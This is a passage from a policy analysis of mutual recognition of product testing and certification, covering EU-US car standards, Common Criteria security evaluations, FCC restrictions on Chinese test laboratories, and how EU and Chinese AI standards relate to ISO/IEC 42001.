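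Earlier that summer the Commission had told campaigners that the talks would go no further than simplifying assessment, for example through "partial recognition of test results" where the two sides' requirements were identical. *European Commission reneges on road safety promises*, from the cyclists' federation ECF, contrasts that assurance with the final text. The Commission had described the lowest rung on the ladder of recognition, but later announced something close to the highest.

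Safety groups objected at once. The European Transport Safety Council argued in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) that American rules did not guarantee automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance or pedestrian protection, all of which EU law requires. Transport & Environment noted in *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives* that since 2010 road deaths had fallen by 36% in Europe and risen by 30% in the United States. Differences in speed, road design and distance driven could explain part of that gap, so the missing requirements are the stronger argument.

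The car industry can reasonably reply that American rules are stricter in some respects. The Spokesman-Review reported that European carmakers must fit larger bumpers and tougher protection against rear-end collisions for the American market. But this supports recognition only if the two sets of rules protect people about equally well overall, and a car that protects its driver well in a crash may still be more dangerous to a cyclist.

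The promise on cars seems to have had little effect so far. In 2026 a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that the EU would change its approval systems once the two sides had agreed on recognition, which implies that they hadn't yet done so. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement* (2026) welcomed the implementation of the wider trade deal but still urged both governments to work towards mutual recognition of standards.

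Meanwhile, the two sides were arguing about the few American vehicles that already get into the EU. About 7,000 a year enter through individual vehicle approval, according to the trade-press report *Safety rules endangering presence of US bakkies in Europe* (Dealerfloor, 2026; "bakkies" are pick-up trucks). *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026) reported that American carmakers considered the EU's rules for individual approval too restrictive for large pick-ups.

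The rules were also moving apart. From 7 July 2026, the EU required new cars and vans to have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The American road safety regulator delayed its own automatic emergency braking mandate by two years (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In November, committees of the European Parliament backed further requirements, including a system that detects children left in a car (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*, 2026). Each new difference makes it harder for European regulators to argue that the two sets of rules are equivalent.

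Other American trade deals of 2025 asked partners to accept American rules or certificates without a matching American promise. Indonesia agreed to accept cars built to American safety and emissions standards, and FDA certificates for medical devices and medicines. Japan agreed to accept American-made cars that met American safety standards without retesting them. These commitments are as one-sided as Britain's acceptance of the CE mark, but Indonesia and Japan made them while negotiating to avoid higher American tariffs, so Bradford's theory doesn't explain them. They depend on the importing governments continuing to think lower tariffs are worth the concession.

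## Does security rivalry end recognition?

When Indonesia accepts an American certificate for a medical device, it risks that the assessor missed a fault. A government that relies on a foreign laboratory's report about a router also risks that the laboratory noticed a weakness and kept quiet because its own government wanted it to. Allies may accept that risk with each other, but rivals have good reason not to.

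### How the Common Criteria work

The main international arrangement for certifying digital security is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose members are mostly government cybersecurity agencies. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. An evaluation has three main steps:

1. The manufacturer writes a security target, which describes the threats the product faces and how it is supposed to resist them. It may follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.
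2. A licensed laboratory studies the design documents and manuals, tests the product and looks for weaknesses an attacker could use.
3. A certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly checks that the security functions do what the manufacturer claims. At EAL4 it also examines the detailed design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to support the design with mathematical proofs. A firewall certified at EAL4 against a narrow list of threats could be easier to break into than one certified at EAL2 against a long list.

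Some members of the Common Criteria arrangement issue certificates, and others only accept them. The issuers include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as accepting members in the summer of 2025, bringing the total to 36 members. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members follow its work on real evaluations, much as accreditation bodies inspect each other.

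### Less to accept, more members

Under the arrangement of 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, they have only had to accept certificates based on a collaborative protection profile and, for everything else, levels up to EAL2, as Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI) explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

Rivalry between members doesn't explain the change, because they kept recognizing each other's more in-depth evaluations where they could compare the work and stopped elsewhere. Evaluations at EAL4 were slow and expensive, and because manufacturers wrote their own security targets, two laboratories could examine similar firewalls in quite different ways. A collaborative profile, which manufacturers, laboratories and governments write together, sets out the tests for a type of product in enough detail that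 different laboratories should get the same result.

The narrower promise doesn't seem to have deterred countries from joining. The arrangement had 26 members when it announced the revision, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a conference report by the consultancy Corsec. It has gained ten since then, though the revision also reduced what a country that only accepts certificates has to accept.

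European governments wanted more than this and already had a separate agreement, SOG-IS. SOG-IS (2010) covered the Common Criteria and an older European standard. Members recognised certificates for ordinary products up to EAL4, and for smart cards and some other hardware at higher levels if the issuing country had proven expertise in them. France and Germany also recognise each other's certificates for a quicker, fixed-time evaluation. Their agreement, published by the French agency ANSSI, rests on trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence".

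SOG-IS was still an agreement between agencies. The EU turned it into law through the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025. The scheme is voluntary for manufacturers unless another law requires it, but every member state must recognise the certificates.

| Arrangement | What members must recognise |
|---|---|
| CCRA, 2000 | Up to EAL4 |
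| CCRA, 2014 | Collaborative profiles; otherwise up to EAL2 |
| SOG-IS | Up to EAL4; higher for smart cards and some hardware |
| EUCC | All EUCC certificates, "substantial" or "high" |

EUCC's two levels depend on how hard the laboratory tried to break the product. The Common Criteria grade this effort from 1 to 5. Under Regulation 2024/482, grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". The worldwide arrangement, the CCRA, generally recognises certificates only up to EAL2, which requires grade 2, so its limit falls about where the EU's "high" level begins. The two systems still work side by side, and Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has procedures for this that draw on a document the CCRA's committee issued in March 2025. A country outside the EU needs an agreement with the EU to issue EUCC certificates.

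### China and classified information

China does not belong to the CCRA, although it has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard and has its own evaluation centres. The standard has therefore spread to China, but China and the CCRA members do not accept each other's certificates. Chinese manufacturers can still get certificates from members. Huawei has had products certified in Europe, including an operating system in Germany, and the other members recognise those certificates. The United States nevertheless bans new Huawei telecoms equipment on security grounds, whatever a laboratory finds.

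Common Criteria's text of the arrangement also allows a government to decline to recognise a foreign certificate when it wants to use the product to protect classified information. This exception covers much of what armed forces buy, but it doesn't exempt military purchasing in general. An army buying a firewall for an unclassified payroll system, for example, has no special right to ignore the certificate. It still doesn't have to buy the firewall, because recognising a certificate only means accepting that it is valid.

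In practice, some defence buyers use the arrangement. American agencies must choose certified commercial products for many national security systems, and the United States will list a product that another member certified if it meets an American-approved profile. The WTO's agreement on government purchasing is more permissive because governments can set aside its rules for arms and for anything indispensable to national defence.

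### The American ownership test

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, has gone much further than refusing certificates for classified uses. Phones, routers and wireless heart monitors need its authorisation. For most such devices, a recognised laboratory measures the radio signals, and a private certifier reviews the results and grants the certificate. Certifiers had to be in the United States or a country with a mutual recognition agreement, but laboratories could be in China if an accreditor the FCC recognised had approved them.

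In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule barring any laboratory, certifier or laboratory accreditor that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs (*Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, 2025). Prohibited entities include companies on several American security and sanctions lists, and governments that the Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries. At the time, those governments were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the department's list also named the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

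The FCC counts a stake of 10% or more in a laboratory's shares or votes as ownership, whether it is held directly or through other companies. If a Chinese city government owns 12% of a laboratory in Shenzhen, the laboratory loses its recognition even if it has never made a bad measurement. If the city owns 8%, the laboratory must report the stake, as it must any stake of 5% or more. It may still lose recognition if the city can appoint its managers or control its budget, even if the city has never used that power. The same rules apply to laboratories in allied countries and to testing that supports a supplier's declaration of conformity.

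Radio World's *FCC adopts new rule to protect comms sector from foreign adversaries* reported that the FCC had previously chosen laboratories mainly for technical competence, not trustworthiness. TAF, a Chinese industry association, argued that accreditation to ISO standards should be enough. The FCC replied that those standards were "a floor, not a ceiling". A competent laboratory could still leak the design of an unreleased phone, or overlook a weakness that a foreign intelligence service wanted to exploit.

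TAF also said that the existing system had worked without security incidents, and that laboratories only test products and don't modify them. TIA, an American trade group, wanted the ban limited at first to laboratories wholly owned by suspect companies. The FCC pointed out that this would let in a laboratory that was 99.99% owned by such a company. The FCC's answer was weaker when TIA asked for specific examples of abuse involving suppliers' declarations, because it said only that it didn't need any. The rule is a precaution, and the FCC defended it mostly by describing what a hostile laboratory could do.

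Accreditation bodies raised different concerns. A2LA, an American accreditor, said its assessors were technical experts who were not equipped to investigate who owned a laboratory. ANAB asked the FCC to confirm that membership in the international accreditation arrangements would not count as "affiliation" with a foreign adversary, since some other signatories are government bodies in adversary countries. The final rule refers to ownership, direction and control instead of affiliation, so American accreditors can apparently stay in the same network as China's, but the FCC will no longer treat the network's approval as sufficient.

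### From ownership to location

By the end of April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or denied recognition to 23 laboratories (FCC news release, 2026). This was a small part of a system with 706 recognised laboratories, certifiers and accreditors, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025). Losing 23 laboratories would do little to reduce American dependence on China, where about three-quarters of certified devices were tested when the FCC adopted the rule.

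The FCC therefore turned to the location of laboratories. A second order with the same title, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), created a faster queue for some new technologies if they have been tested by a laboratory in the United States or a "reciprocal" country, meaning one whose agreements with the United States guarantee equal treatment for American laboratories. The FCC also proposed to stop recognising laboratories anywhere else. Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language* reports that a trade group for American laboratories asked the FCC to draft that rule narrowly.

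On 29 October the commissioners voted unanimously for the wider ban. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, using the agency's data, that Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025. American laboratories tested about 4%. The ban takes effect in December 2028. The delay is understandable because laboratories in the United States and countries with recognition agreements tested about 16% of devices in 2024, and would need roughly six times as much capacity to test them all.

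The wider ban covers a laboratory in Shenzhen even if an American company owns all of it. If the Melbourne company has its heart monitor tested there for the American market, it will have to move the work, perhaps to a laboratory in Australia, which has an agreement with the United States. The FCC cares about location partly because it wants to be able to compel answers from the people who tested a product. Its chair, Brendan Carr, also warned that Chinese laboratories could steal intellectual property or let insecure equipment into the country, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The FCC also wants American laboratories to get equal treatment abroad, an ordinary trade demand that a mutual recognition agreement could meet.

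China's commerce ministry complained that it had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the Americans had responded negatively, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). It also predicted higher testing costs and slower product launches. Even if the two governments signed an agreement, the ownership test would still exclude laboratories in which the Chinese state held 10%.

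China had already retaliated against American certifiers. In August it stopped them from carrying out follow-up factory inspections for its compulsory product certification, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). It also banned anyone in China from doing business with Compliance Testing LLC, an American testing firm. Like the FCC, China was objecting to a testing firm's allegiance. The ministry said it acted because the firm had helped the FCC take its measures, as Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026) reported.

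### Competence and allegiance

Two Chinese laboratories lost or stood to lose American recognition for different reasons. The FCC moved against SLG-CPC, in Dongguan, after investigators forced the lab to admit to problems with material it had submitted, according to Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing*. In November 2026 the FCC removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen because of a state-owned stake, according to D'Attaray's *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (2026). SGS-CSTC is a joint venture between a Chinese state-owned group and the Swiss company SGS, one of the world's largest testing firms.

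Accreditation, backed by peer evaluation, can deal with much of the doubt about a laboratory like SLG-CPC, because assessors can check its work and make it fix any problems they find. SGS-CSTC Shenzhen could pass every such check and still be excluded, because the FCC objects to its owner.

The accreditation standards also require impartiality, but in practice assessors mostly look for conflicts of interest, such as a laboratory testing a product it helped to design. They can't find out what an intelligence service will ask of the laboratory next year, and a laboratory that intended to cheat on one important device could do honest work whenever assessors were watching. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that Chinese law can force any firm under its jurisdiction to cooperate with the state, so no such firm could credibly show that it was independent.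 If that is right, better equipment and more audits would not establish such a firm's independence.

A suspicious government has some options short of a ban. It could buy devices in shops and have a trusted laboratory retest them, which would catch many false results. The FCC is already revising its checks on products after they go on sale. But retesting wouldn't reveal whether the first laboratory had copied the designs.

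### Labels between friends

Governments that trust each other have found it fairly easy to arrange recognition for connected devices. In 2020, Singapore introduced a cybersecurity label for products such as cameras and home routers. The lower two of its four levels rely largely on the manufacturer's declarations, and the upper two also require laboratory tests. Singapore agreed on mutual recognition with Finland in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024.

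The first two agreements reflect differences in how the labels work. Singapore treats the Finnish label, which involves testing, as equal to its third level, and the German label, which rests mainly on the manufacturer's declaration, as equal to its second. These agreements go further than an ordinary MRA, because each country accepts a label awarded under the other's scheme. But the labels are mostly voluntary and the governments are on good terms, so the agreements are weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

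The United States created a similar label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. From the start, the FCC barred companies with ties to foreign adversaries from carrying the label, testing products for it or helping to run it. In December 2024 it chose UL Solutions, an American safety-testing company, as the lead administrator. Six months later the FCC began investigating UL's links to China, where UL has a joint venture with a state-owned inspection group. UL was still under investigation when the United States and the EU promised in 2025 to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity. It gave up the administrator role in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *FCC Corrects Telecom Lab Rules, Including a Missing Word* (2026) lists a new federal notice on cybersecurity labelling, so the FCC has not abandoned the subject.

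## Does the EU accept international AI standards as proof of compliance?

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, does not by itself satisfy the EU's AI Act. The European Commission examined the standard, found it unsuitable for the purpose, and in October 2026 gave legal effect to a European one. But the European standard draws a good deal from international texts, and many developers outside the EU won't need a certificate to sell there.

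The heart monitor company in Melbourne sells software that analyses the patch's readings and warns nurses. Another Melbourne company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act probably treats both products as high-risk, which brings the heaviest duties, but the companies will have to prove compliance in different ways.

### How a standard opens the market

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds that the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must have a quality management system. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, without giving a figure. EU product laws have left such details to standards since 1985. For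 AI, the process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards. It first did so in May 2023.
2. CEN and CENELEC pass the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.
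4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

The standard remains voluntary after the Commission cites it. A provider may use a different standard or its own method, but must then show that the result meets the law. The October 2025 draft of the EU's quality management standard, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists "other standards" and in-house technical solutions among the acceptable approaches. An international standard can therefore serve as evidence of compliance even if it gives no presumption of conformity.

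### Who has to assess the system

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing, and most providers of systems for these uses will assess their own compliance. A hiring-software company, for example, checks its own documentation and quality management system, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark without needing approval from an outside body.

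Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the technical requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Missing standards are therefore a bigger problem for a facial recognition company than for one that sells hiring software.

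AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's usual assessment, which now also covers the AI Act's requirements. The heart monitor company would deal with a notified body anyway, which would also examine the alert software. But adding AI does not automatically mean a notified body must be involved. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where a product law allows it.

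Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act for particular types of AI, although those already designated under the product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This gives them time to apply, but they will still need the new designation because the period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU may do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. There seems to be no such agreement for the Act yet. The duties haven't begun, so governments have had little reason to hurry, and older mutual recognition agreements don't automatically cover new laws, as Swiss makers of medical devices found in 2021.

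A certifier in Melbourne therefore can't approve the heart monitor's software for the EU, however good its accreditation. The hiring-software company needs no certificate, but it does need to know which standard will protect it if a regulator asks questions.

### Two standards and three duties

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. Companies can already buy certification to the standard. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers.

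According to Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British Standards Institution, ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance that an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 gives assurance that a provider keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act, from design to retirement. The comparison below draws on the webinar and on the draft that CEN circulated for comment.

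| Duty | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | A written strategy covering each legal requirement that applies |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of AI systems in use, to satisfy Article 72 |
| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | A process for reporting to the authorities, to satisfy Article 73 |

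Suppose an update makes the hiring software reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Under EN 18286, the company should have a plan for collecting evidence about how the software performs once customers use it, so it should notice the change. The draft's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count as one. The company would then have to report it, usually within 15 days of finding out. The company should already have set out in its compliance strategy how it meets the Act's requirements on data and accuracy, and which standards or other methods it relies on for each.

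The table slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since the standard includes controls on monitoring AI systems and on telling users about incidents. A careful company with a certificate may already do much of what EN 18286 requires. But companies can leave out controls if they justify it, so the certificate alone doesn't show that a company has a procedure for reporting discrimination to a European authority.

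This freedom to choose is partly why ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said its checklist for harmonised standards requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Under the draft, a provider therefore can't pick from a list of controls as it can under ISO/IEC 42001, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* in the adamleonsmith newsletter.

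The Commission gave a more basic reason for rejecting the international standard, finding "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice often means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its aims. Draft EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. If the hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, that is a harm under the European definition even if the company loses nothing.

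ISO/IEC 42001 also tells organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so the two are closer than these definitions suggest. Still, an organisation could follow the standard well and leave out duties that Article 17 requires. The Commission's conclusion seems reasonable on the legal question, but it doesn't show that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates manage AI badly.

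CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, which commits their members to publishing it as a national standard. But a standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal for that purpose. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate does not give a company that presumption, whether the company is inside or outside the EU.

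### What the October citation covers

EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

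EN 18286 covers only the quality management system. The hiring-software company could follow every clause and still need other evidence that its data are suitable, its software is accurate and a person can overrule it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that the standard "changes everything", but also calls it one of the first building blocks in a larger set.

There is also some doubt about whether the presumption covers quality management, which is in Article 17. The European Commission's revised request for standards described Article 40, the source of the presumption, as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But the 2026 amending regulation refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", and the Commission presumably cited EN 18286 because it wanted providers to rely on it. A court might have to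 settle the question if an authority challenged a provider that had followed the standard.

The legal benefit comes from following the standard and doesn't require a certificate. Naderi and colleagues, whose employer sells certification, present "EN 18286 certification" as one possible route to presumed conformity. A certificate could help the hiring-software company persuade a customer or a regulator, but the Act doesn't require one. A certificate from a private certifier wouldn't replace the notified body assessment that the heart monitor company needs.

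### Standards taken over and standards written afresh

European standards bodies often adopt international texts. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between the IEC and CENELEC, one side can lead the drafting while both put the same text to a vote. The European bodies can also adopt a finished international standard. This spares experts from writing the same standard twice and companies from following two.

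CEN and CENELEC's members come from 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Turkey, and must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. EN 18286 should therefore become a British standard, even though Britain has no AI Act for it to support.

JTC 21 has adopted ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. It has also worked on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging what AI systems do, in parallel with the international committee. But it decided to write new standards for most of the Act's requirements. The list below comes from the webinar by Naderi and colleagues, who in July 2026 described every standard on it except EN 18286 as a draft.

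| European standard | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

JTC 21 adopted the international guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, and then wrote its own standard on the same subject. The guidance helps an organisation manage its own risks but sets no requirements that an assessor could check. A standard supporting Article 9 must tell providers how to find and reduce risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A shared vocabulary is easier to accept because it doesn't determine how much protection people get.

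### Late drafts and a shortcut

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. JTC 21 approved the quality management project only in October 2024, and in February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up their standards work, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

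A consumer group or small company could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry and still see the text published, because the shortcut leaves such comments for the next version. If the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on the flawed text until then. A small drafting group also favours organisations that can afford to send an expert to every meeting. CEN and CENELEC had already said that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission can also refuse to cite a poor standard, which is probably the best protection. EN 18286 was further along than the six drafts, and CEN's record for it lists a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

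The shortcut was more sensitive because people were already arguing about who controlled JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission answered that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission held no official statistics itself, and this figure comes from a questionnaire the committee ran in March 2025, whose results are on a platform only insiders can use. Outsiders can't check whether the "independent" experts include consultants with technology companies as clients.

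Some organisations outside big business hold influential positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who can explain the law but can't vote or write the standards.

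The Commission rejected stricter rules on conflicts of interest because they would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in official minutes. The need for technical knowledge is a fair reason to include the companies, but a weak reason not to publish their names.

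In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman thought the Commission reviewed the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission already accepts that cited standards form part of EU law and that it must disclose them on request. By that reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October, when it was too late to influence the standard.

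### More time for the law

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products. EU legislators published the amending regulation nine days before the first of these dates. It sets 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, including the heart monitor. The regulation cites missing standards and guidance, as well as governments that were slow to set up their national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

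A company can also usually keep selling a system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the new dates. This exemption lasts until the company significantly changes the design. The standards therefore matter less at first, though most AI companies change their products often.

Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which would give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Legislators chose to wait for JTC 21, even though a Commission text might have been ready sooner. Their decision suggests how much EU product law depends on private standards bodies. Waiting also gave foreign companies that already use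 international standards more time to see what the European ones would add.

### A European split or an added layer?

EN 18286 seems to support the third prediction, that certification splits along national lines. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 for customers elsewhere now has a second standard to consider for Europe, with its own definitions and evidence. For medical devices, the EU cited ISO 13485 with a European annex explaining which legal requirements the standard covers. It could have asked for something similar for AI, perhaps with an extra European chapter on incident reporting.

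The EU could probably rely on the exceptions to the WTO's rule on using international standards. Protecting people from unsafe or discriminatory AI is a legitimate aim, and the Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 approaches risk differently is the kind of reason a government would give. The EU would find it harder to defend a European standard that repeated an international one with small changes.

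The EU is probably better described as adding legal requirements to a shared base. ISO/IEC 42001 could hardly contain the duties in Articles 72 and 73, because most countries have no such articles. ISO 13485 was easier to adopt because it was written with medical regulation in mind from the start. The draft EN 18286 takes many of its definitions from ISO and has annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Naderi and colleagues found that the European standard and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap heavily in leadership, planning, documentation, staff support and performance reviews, and least in controls on individual AI systems.

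They also went through EN 18286 clause by clause to see how much of it would make sense for a provider with no high-risk systems. About 47% could apply as written and 37% with some reinterpretation. The other 16% depended too closely on the Act to make sense outside it. These are the judgements of a certifier with a commercial interest in both standards, but they fit the draft's contents.

An ISO/IEC 42001 system would be a useful start for the hiring-software company, but it would not need a certificate. The heart monitor company can build the Act's requirements into its existing ISO 13485 system, since Article 17 allows this for providers covered by sector laws. Doing so may help it more than buying an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

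The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will be a better test of the two readings, because European and international experts developed it together while the Act was taking shape. If the Commission cites it, a developer in Melbourne will be able to use the same international text at home and as legal proof of compliance in the EU. If the Commission rejects even this standard, it will be much harder to argue that Europe is only adding a layer.

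## How far do China's AI standards and certificates follow international ones?

China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act, with few changes beyond the title. Chinese committees borrow from international texts on AI risks and add their own requirements. Their rules on what AI systems show or say to the public are designed to fit Chinese law. Chinese authorities keep a good deal of control over who certifies and how in all of these areas.

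### Who writes the standards and who certifies

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees both standards and certification. It includes SAC, which approves national standards, and CNCA, which writes rules for certifiers.

| Body | Main work | International link |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, the national standards administration | Approves national standards | Chooses the Chinese committees that mirror those of ISO and the IEC |
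| TC28/SC42, a subcommittee on AI | General AI standards | Mirrors the ISO/IEC committee on AI |
| TC260, the cybersecurity committee | Security of AI services and agents | Set up a study group on international standards in 2026 |
| MIIT/TC1, the industry ministry's AI committee | AI standards for industry | Has taken a robot-testing standard to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |
| CESI, an electronics standards institute | Runs the secretariats of SC42 and TC260 | Advises exporters on foreign standards |
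| CNCA, the certification and accreditation administration | Rules for certification | Seeks recognition agreements |
| CNAS, the accreditation service | Accredits laboratories and certifiers | Signed the old worldwide arrangement for laboratories |

Much of the English-language information about these bodies comes from SESEC, a project funded by the European Commission and European standards bodies to monitor Chinese standards. It writes for European exporters, so it may be quick to warn of new barriers.

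Some of the bodies overlap. MIIT/TC1 attracted more than 800 member organisations in its first year, and SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* predicted that it might compete with SC42. But the industry ministry is involved in both, since it also administers TC28, SC42's parent committee, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

CESI's position is more unusual because it helped to draft the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001 and is now testing companies against a Chinese standard on AI risk. ISO, by contrast, issues no certificates. An institute that helps to write a standard will understand it well, but a company that disagrees with CESI's interpretation of a standard may struggle to get an independent second opinion.

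### Mandatory, recommended and guidance documents

The letters at the start of a Chinese standard's number show how binding it is. GB is short for *guobiao*, or national standard.

- **GB** standards are mandatory, so they work as technical regulations. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* considers their authority almost equal to that of law, and often more useful to compliance staff because they give exact instructions.
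- **GB/T** standards are recommended. Companies may ignore them unless a law, a contract or an important customer requires otherwise.
- **GB/Z** documents offer technical guidance, often on technology that is still changing quickly.

SESEC reports that GB/Z guidance documents increasingly serve as first drafts of formal standards. Experts at SC42's December 2025 meeting said that guidance on AI agents and consumer devices might later become a recommended or even mandatory standard. Companies have time to object at the guidance stage. In April 2026, two working groups reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, seven of which were GB/Z documents. One of the seven drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many of the major chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

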